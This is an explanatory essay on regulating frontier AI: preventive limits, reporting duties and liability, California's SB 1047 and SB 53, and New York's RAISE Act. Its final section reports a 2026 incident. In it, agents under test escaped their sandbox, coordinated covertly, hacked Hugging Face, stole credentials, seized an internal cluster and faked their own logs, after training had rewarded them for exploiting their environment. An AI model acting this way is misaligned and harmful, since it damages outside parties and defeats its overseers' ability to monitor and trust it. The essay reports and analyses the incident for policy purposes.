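# Preventive limits versus after-the-fact reporting duties in regulating powerful AI systems

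## Preventive limits and reporting duties: what each does and when each should work

Governments can regulate powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before or after it causes harm. Rules that apply before harm, which lawyers call *ex ante*, can forbid a use, require a safeguard or make a company wait for approval. Rules that apply afterwards, called *ex post*, can require the company to tell an authority what happened. The choice between them is much older than AI, and many dangerous industries are subject to both ex ante rules, such as fire codes, and ex post rules, such as duties to report accidents.

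These systems are mostly general-purpose models, which companies train on very large amounts of data to do many kinds of work. Many now operate as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or controlling equipment. Some laws have specific rules for "frontier developers", the companies that train the most capable of these models, though the laws differ on which companies qualify.

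### Four tools on one timeline

Suppose a company designs and trains an AI agent to balance supply and demand on a regional power grid, then releases it to a utility. The agent later opens the wrong breakers and blacks out a city. The law can apply at any of these stages, from design to the blackout.

A *preventive limit* applies before the blackout. A legislature might ban agents from operating breakers, require a human operator to confirm each switching command, or forbid release until a regulator issues a permit.

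A *duty to weigh* also applies before the blackout, but it may leave the final choice to the company. The company must identify and consider certain effects of an action, often in an *impact assessment*, a written study done before anyone approves the action. Many of these are *external effects*, or externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision, such as residents who never chose to have an agent run their grid. (Researchers who build AI agents use *side effect* to mean a change that an agent causes and that its task did not call for.) *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) calls such duties "evaluation obligations" and contrasts them with mandates, which prescribe specific conduct. In its purest form, a company could satisfy a duty to weigh by documenting a risk and then accepting it. This is one reason people dispute the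 case for extending the duty to AI systems' physical effects on outsiders, which is discussed later with driverless cars.

A *reporting duty* requires a company to tell an authority about a harm or a dangerous event after it has happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that what counts as reportable depends on the statute. The European Union's AI Act uses the term *serious incident* for an event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses *critical safety incident*, which includes one kind of event that need not injure anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's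 controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. These definitions determine whether a company must report a *near miss*, a dangerous event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If an AI agent issued a command that would have caused a blackout and an operator reversed it in time, the EU definition would not cover the episode, and California's would cover it only if the agent had been deceiving its developer.

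*Liability* is the obligation to pay for harm done, which victims or the state enforce after the event. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, distinguishes two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident must always pay for the harm. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the standard that courts set. Payment comes after the harm, but the prospect of paying can change what a company does years earlier. For that reason, *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, treats liability as partly responsive and partly preventive.

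A report has less force of its own, because it helps only through the people who read it. A report on the blackout does not restore the power or compensate the shopkeeper whose freezers thawed. But a regulator who reads it can order the company to withdraw the agent, or require a safeguard from every company with a similar one. Another developer can look for the same fault in its own system. A plaintiff can use the report to show a court what caused the loss, and the public can switch to another company or press for a new law. Each of these uses depends on the report reaching the right reader. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that when records stay inside a developer, outsiders can neither analyse the incident nor hold the developer to account. A confidential report to a regulator may lead to a better safeguard next year, but it does not help a victim who is trying to work out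 whom to sue.

### Shavell's four determinants

The standard economic analysis of control before and after harm compares safety regulation with liability. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) names four considerations that determine which works better. Shavell's framework is also a good way to see what reporting duties can change, although he did not include them in his comparison.

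The choice depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A man chopping down a tree in his own backyard knows far better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let him decide and charge him for any damage. When assessing the danger takes medical or ecological expertise, a public authority may know more.

Another factor is whether the injurer can pay. A firm whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause is *judgment-proof*, and any harm beyond what it can pay for costs it nothing. Shavell gives hotel fires and collapsing dams as examples. The injurer must also face a real chance of being sued. Victims may never sue if the harm is hard to trace, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue.

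The remaining consideration is administrative cost, where after-the-fact control has an advantage. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates this with restaurant sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and lowers the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, so it is worth $3,000. Suppose that checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500. An inspector spends that amount on every restaurant. A court checks only after a fire, so it spends an average of 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. The owner still installs the sprinklers, because going without them means an expected liability of $4,000. Reporting duties offer part of this saving, since the authority has nothing to review until something happens. But the company still bears the cost of monitoring its systems all the time to know when it has something to report.

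Developers of frontier AI usually know their models better than officials do, which favours liability. But the largest harms that people fear from these models would be more than most companies could pay for and might be hard to trace, which favours preventive limits. Shavell judged that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints.

### What a reporting duty changes in the arithmetic

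Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put three of the four considerations into a formula and left administrative cost aside. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when the firm minimises

x + p(x) · h

But the firm pays only if someone sues it, which happens with probability *q*, and it can never pay more than its assets, *y*. So it minimises

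x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

where min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

A precaution that costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point is worth $100 million to society (1% × $10 billion), five times its cost. But a firm with $1 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued gains only $5 million from it (1% × 50% × $1 billion), so the firm rationally refuses to spend the $20 million.

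A reporting duty can raise *q*, because victims who learn what happened are more likely to sue and to win. But even if the duty made a successful suit certain, the firm's gain would double to $10 million and the firm would still refuse.

| Situation | Chance of suit | Most the firm (or its insurer) pays | Gain from the precaution | Spends $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | $1 billion | $5 million | No |
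| Reporting makes suit certain | 100% | $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| Full compulsory insurance, no reporting | 50% | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Both | 100% | $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |

The obstacle is the firm's assets, *y*, which a report cannot increase. Even if suit were certain, the firm would need $2 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Higher damages would not help either. Shavell's usual remedy for injurers who sometimes escape suit is to multiply damages by 1/*q*, which here would raise them to $20 billion, but this firm could pay only a tenth of the original damages. The formula also leaves out the customers a firm may lose after a public report, but a firm cannot lose more than it is worth.

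Compulsory insurance does address the problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how premiums that track risk make a firm pay for expected losses in advance and over time, and why the law has to require the insurance: a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure against bills it will never pay. The table assumes that an insurer would write $10 billion of cover and could see whether the firm had taken the precaution, but neither assumption is safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

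A preventive limit does not depend on *q* or *y*. A regulator who knows the figures can make the $20 million precaution a condition of operating. Reports may matter most as a source of those figures. If officials think the worst case is a $1 billion harm, they will value the precaution at $10 million and reasonably decline to require it. A truthful report of a near-catastrophe could correct that estimate, and the resulting rule would bind every developer, including those with no assets to lose. In this example, the report helps mainly by informing the next preventive limit and does very little to deter the firm.

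The firm may also simply disagree about the danger. If its managers believe that the precaution lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and not a whole one, they will value it at $10 million even with unlimited assets and certain suit. Guerreiro and colleagues build their model around this possibility. They assume that developers are more optimistic than society and that regulators cannot observe how optimistic, and they find that charges based on either expected or realised harm then generally fail to produce the right amount of testing and release. The policy that does work in their model has two stages. The regulator either permits release or orders a trial on a limited group of users, and then uses what the trial reveals to approve the system or have it withdrawn. (Whether governments should approve models before release at all became a live dispute in the United States in 2026.)

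### Why economists usually recommend both

Shavell's main result is that using regulation and liability together is "generally socially advantageous" (Shavell 1984, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, the published version of the model). Regulators cannot see each firm's risk, so they set one standard for all firms, based on the average. Firms with little capacity for harm then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous firms spend too little. Liability can lead a dangerous firm to do more than the standard requires if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard, which reduces the burden on safer firms.

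In Shavell's model, how far liability lowers the best regulatory standard depends on firms' assets and the chance of suit. In his numerical illustration, firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard for regulation alone is $86.12 of care per firm. If firms also face liability, with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard drops to $70, which binds only the few firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 and 50%, it returns to $86.12, because liability no longer leads any firm to take more care than the standard requires.

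The AI firm in the worked example expects to pay five cents for each dollar of harm, whereas even the most dangerous firm in Shavell's last case expects to pay thirty. So his analysis leans towards preventive limits for catastrophic harms, with lawsuits as a weak supplement. The argument for using both still holds for more ordinary harms that a large company can pay for. The whole analysis depends on the regulator knowing at least the range of risks across firms, which is a strong assumption for a new technology.

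Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on firms going bankrupt or escaping lawsuits. They argued that a firm cannot be sure what a court will later regard as adequate care, especially with new technology such as genetic engineering, their example. The firm may therefore take too much care or too little, depending on the circumstances, and a safety standard set in advance can correct some of the error. They also observed that practice was already ahead of theory. American drug makers had to test their products before the Food and Drug Administration would license them, and faced strict liability afterwards.

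Shavell argues that when regulation and liability are used together, a firm that has met every regulation should not be immune from suit. Courts look closely at few cases, so they can examine details that would be too expensive for an inspector to check everywhere.

### Reversibility, speed and who bears the cost

Curl and Rozenshtein add considerations that the formula leaves out, including that preventive measures are worth more when the harm cannot be undone. Compensation does not reverse a death, for example, and voters cannot take back their votes after interference has swung an election. Reversibility also matters when a company releases a system. Guerreiro and colleagues find limited trials valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible, but a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model run, cannot recall the copies.

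The speed of the harm matters for a similar reason. An attack on critical infrastructure, or a faked video in the last days of a campaign, may do all its damage before anyone can respond. Under the EU AI Act, Sidhu and colleagues note, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Those deadlines are short for an investigation, but a blackout could do much of its damage before the report is due. A biased lending system does its harm over years, so a report in the first month could protect most of the people it would otherwise have turned down.

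The tools also put the cost on different people. Developers initially pay for preventive measures and usually pass the expense on to customers. After-the-fact remedies leave the loss with the victims, who must seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. Curl and Rozenshtein expect such a system to undercompensate people who cannot afford lawyers, and large groups whose members each lose too little to sue. These are the people for whom Shavell's *q* is low. A public report can help them somewhat by showing that they have been harmed and by whom, but it does not cover their legal fees.

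### When to write the rule and when to check it

Gillis and colleagues argue that deciding when to regulate means choosing both which stage a rule governs and when someone checks whether the company obeyed it. They divide the life of an algorithm at training and deployment. A rule about which data a company may use governs the stage before training. A rule about how the finished model must behave governs what they call the *ex-interim* stage, after training but before deployment. Both rules are preventive limits in the sense used here, but a regulator can check compliance with either one in advance or wait until something goes wrong.

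The paper's example is a lender with a credit model. The regulator wants the lender to lend freely when the economy will be strong and cautiously when it will be weak, but the lender earns more from risky lending in either case. In three-quarters of cases, the training data suggest a strong economy, but the economy turns out to be weak in a third of those cases. In the remaining quarter, the data show with certainty that the economy will be weak. Without regulation, the lender always chooses risky lending, and the regulator's average payoff is 2 on the paper's scale.

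If the regulator heavily punishes every bad outcome, the lender becomes cautious all the time, even when risky lending would have been best for everyone. The regulator's payoff stays at 2 and the lender's profit falls from 4 to 2.5, because the lender is punished for bad luck as well as bad decisions. If the regulator instead inspects the model before deployment, the lender takes risks only when the data justify them, and the regulator's payoff rises to 2.75, minus the cost of inspection. In this example, the regulator does better still by inspecting only after a bad outcome and punishing the lender only if its model was unreasonable given what the lender knew. The lender behaves just as well, and the regulator pays for an inspection only one time in four.

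In the last arrangement, a report triggers an inspection, which tests compliance with a preventive limit that was already in force. This makes the reporting duty more useful than if it only informed future lawsuits. The arrangement needs a standard set before the accident, records that survive it, and a penalty large enough to matter to the firm, which is again a problem if the firm has too few assets to pay. Gillis and colleagues therefore consider after-the-fact rules less desirable in high-risk domains, where a regulator may want to prevent the harm outright. Their results also depend on the numbers chosen. A milder penalty for bad outcomes would have led this lender to the right choice without an inspection, though they warn that this stops working reliably once the data can never rule out a strong economy.

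### Where each tool is weakest

The main weakness of a preventive limit is that someone has to predict the harm. A regulator who guesses wrong may ban something harmless and allow something dangerous. Curl and Rozenshtein regard overbreadth as a particular risk for general-purpose systems, which have so many applications. The rule that stops an agent from operating breakers during a malfunction also stops it from isolating a fault faster than a human could. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further, arguing that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once a system is in use. This is a good argument for having something in place after release, but a weaker one against limits on dangers that people can already describe, such as an agent with unsupervised control of a grid.

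A reporting duty does not require anyone to predict harm, but it usually takes effect only after somebody has been hurt. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields reduce this problem by also collecting reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

The company also has to notice the event. In one study they cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The company must also be willing to report the event, but if a report raises the chance of a lawsuit, the company has reason to delay it or word it vaguely. Legislators can offer a *safe harbour*, a promise to waive or reduce punishment for those who report promptly and fully. This encourages candour but gives up some deterrence. For the firm in the worked example, that looks worthwhile, since the threat of a lawsuit was worth only $5 million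 and the regulator's ignorance could cost far more.

Regulators have nonetheless come to favour reporting. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes them as having converged on governance after deployment, centred on monitoring and incident reporting. However, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan. Where duties do exist, a developer reports only on its own model and a deployer only on its own use of it. None of these laws requires anyone to combine the reports or compare them across models. If agents from three developers each caused a small outage through the same flaw, all three reports could be accurate without anyone noticing the pattern.

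## California: from a bar on risky releases to a duty to report incidents

California's legislature has passed both kinds of bill for frontier AI. In 2024 it approved SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which contains no such bar and relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, so the differences between them give a fair idea of what Newsom would sign.

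### What SB 1047 would have required before release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity.

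Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and put a written safety and security protocol into effect. A "full shutdown" meant halting training and switching off every copy the developer controlled, so a company that had published its model's weights would not have had to disable the copies on other people's computers. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, suddenly switching off an agent that is balancing a power grid could cause a blackout.

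The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer wrote the protocol, but the law required that its precautions, if carried out, amount to reasonable care. The public would see a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could read the whole document.

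Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The developer also could not make the model publicly or commercially available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same prohibition applied to using the model inside the company for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

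This limit was preventive, but no official would have had to approve a release. The developer would have made the first judgment about a model's risk, and the attorney general could have challenged it in court and sought an injunction before a disaster happened. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and one of the developer's senior officers would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest models covered, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

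SB 1047 also included a broad reporting duty. Developers would have had 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. Because the duty applied even if nobody was hurt, it would have covered near misses, which most AI reporting laws leave out.

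### The veto and the argument over it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted the need to regulate before harm occurs. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that safety protocols were necessary. He mainly objected to which models the bill covered. He argued that training cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, that a smaller, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, and that a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

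These objections conflict. If small models are dangerous, the law should cover more of them, but if large models often do harmless work, it should cover less. In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener similarly complained that Newsom's message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The complaint about computing power is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's later signing of SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His point about context is stronger for ordinary harms, since a biased model does more damage in a bank's lending department than in a video game. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever that person can access it.

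CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's position as the global hub of AI at risk. Several of the largest developers also opposed it. A more specific worry is that nobody knew what a court would consider an "unreasonable" risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's argument about uncertain standards of care suggests that a cautious developer might have held back a useful model, while a bolder one might have guessed that a court would side with it.

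Supporters of SB 1047 thought critics exaggerated its burden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that the required safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes much of the protocol, but not the bar on release, which would have bound even a developer that had fully followed its own policy. Wiener argued that the large companies had already made admirable safety commitments, but that nobody could enforce them. SB 53 addresses that problem fairly directly by making many of those commitments enforceable while leaving the companies to write them.

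### SB 53: who it covers and what they must do before harm

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group on frontier models, and Wiener wrote a new bill while the group was working. The new bill covers many of the same stages as SB 1047 but requires less at nearly all of them.

| Stage | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability, written protocol | No separate duty |
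| Before release | Test, install safeguards, and do not release at unreasonable risk | Publish a transparency report and follow the company's own framework |
| While the model is in use | Annual outside audit and signed statement | Annual review of the framework, regular summaries of internal-use risk |
| After an incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
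| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the preventive duties apply only to large frontier developers.

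Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The damage threshold is twice that of SB 1047. Environmental harm counts only to the extent that it also injures people or damages someone's property.

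A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, reduces the risk, protects unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. The law does not set the danger thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. It requires a company to withhold a model that crosses a threshold only if the company's own framework does.

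The framework begins as a duty to weigh risks and can become a preventive limit. The company must review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the law leaves the decision to the company. If the company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, however, breaking that promise violates state law. The company can still change the promise, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish it with a justification, so it can loosen a limit first and explain afterwards.

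Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

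Some of the riskiest uses of a model may come before release, while a company is using it to write code or do research. Large developers therefore have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. The state could learn of a danger from these summaries before anyone is hurt, but the law gives the office no power to stop the use they describe.

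According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53*, a draft of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. Developers still do not have to hire one, though an audit may reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

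### What developers must report, and what happens if they do not

SB 53's reporting duty applies to four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
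- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The theft of a frontier model's weights would have been reportable within 72 hours under SB 1047. Under SB 53 the developer has to report it only if someone is hurt or the theft leads to a catastrophe. Or suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and does $900 million of damage without injuring anyone. On a natural reading, that is not reportable either, unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. (The narrowness of these categories became a public issue after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, an incident covered in the next section.)

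The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline is partly preventive, since a warning within a day might let someone prevent the injury. But it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a developer that sees danger coming before any such incident has no reporting deadline.

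The public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents it has reviewed without naming the companies. The summary could help reveal a flaw shared by several developers' models. It would help victims much less, because they would learn that a certain kind of incident had occurred but not necessarily whose model caused it.

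The penalties are modest. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited statement, or breaks its own framework. Each fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the category. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face these fines. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and the penalty section, unlike SB 1047's, does not provide for an injunction.

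The firm in the earlier worked example would not spend $20 million on a precaution because it expected to save only $5 million. If its framework had promised the precaution, the firm would risk a further $1 million for each violation, which might well not change its decision. It might instead leave the precaution out of the framework so that it had fewer commitments to violate. Public criticism and comparison with rivals discourage such omissions, and may matter more than the fine to a company that depends on public trust. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge it.

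SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. It leaves other laws in place, and the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July breach included allegations of public nuisance and unfair business practices.

### New York followed the same path

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began with a preventive limit. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*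 (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's and removed the prohibition. Large developers must now publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

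New York did keep some differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the act. This could matter more than the fines, because an office that reads incident reports and can write rules can more easily respond to one company's accident with a requirement for all companies. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

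### Whether federal law will override the states

SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025, and it gives way in turn to any federal law that pre-empts it. So far there is no such law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump then signed an executive order in December that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, and the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes its view that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". (The same administration was controlling some releases itself within months, as a later section explains.)

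Lawsuits can change a state law even without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block a Colorado law that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on giving notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Like California, Colorado moved from a duty of care to a duty of disclosure.

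Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do falls within these areas. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel at which the technology lobbyist Matt Schruers argued that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the bill's three-year limit on state action: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

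Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan published an outline of a new version under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Under the new version, a state could presumably still pass a bar on release like SB 1047's, though someone would have to decide whether it was more protective than the federal rules. SB 53 remains in force for now, and state lawmakers are considering proposals, prompted by the July breach, to shorten its deadlines and add a shutdown power.

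## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 and what reporting laws required

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. The breach injured no one and did little lasting damage, but it was the first prominent test of the reporting duties in the new AI laws. California officials decided that their law did not require a report, but the EU's law probably did, though partly by luck.

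### What happened between May and July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure what its models could do, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release played the largest part in the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it did release, played a smaller part.

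The problem had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages, and by 26 May agents were using the same server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation either. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, causing an outage. The security team rebuilt the server, incidentally erasing the agents' messages, and evaluations resumed. The people leading the repair did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

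By 8 July the agents were back online with a new message board. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, a period that included roughly two and a half days inside its own systems. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials and some private data. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests. Most of the agents already had the answers but believed that the grading software would also check how they had found them. The software did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

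Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, KQED reported. When it told the public on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, OpenAI still did not know that the agent was its own. From 13 July the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the two events the next day. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from OpenAI's August talk that the company learned of its role when it asked to have the credentials cancelled and found that they no longer worked. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July.

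### What the August investigations could not examine

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and an independent 91-page report came out the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent report came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

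OpenAI traced the behaviour largely to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. As training went on, agents more often tried to probe the surrounding systems and sent each other forbidden messages. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which matters for California's law.

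The outside investigators had a narrower job. METR (2026) sent two staff members and a Redwood contractor to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, without payment, and they concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but Redwood Research notes that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it.

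The independent report is good evidence of how the agents behaved in one week, but it contains much less about OpenAI's conduct. A court deciding whether the company had been negligent would want to know who saw the warnings in May and June, what they understood and why testing continued. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account for those answers, and in it the company admits that it missed several signs.

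### Why the EU's duty probably applied

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track and document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. (A later section covers Article 73's separate duty for high-risk systems.) The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement.

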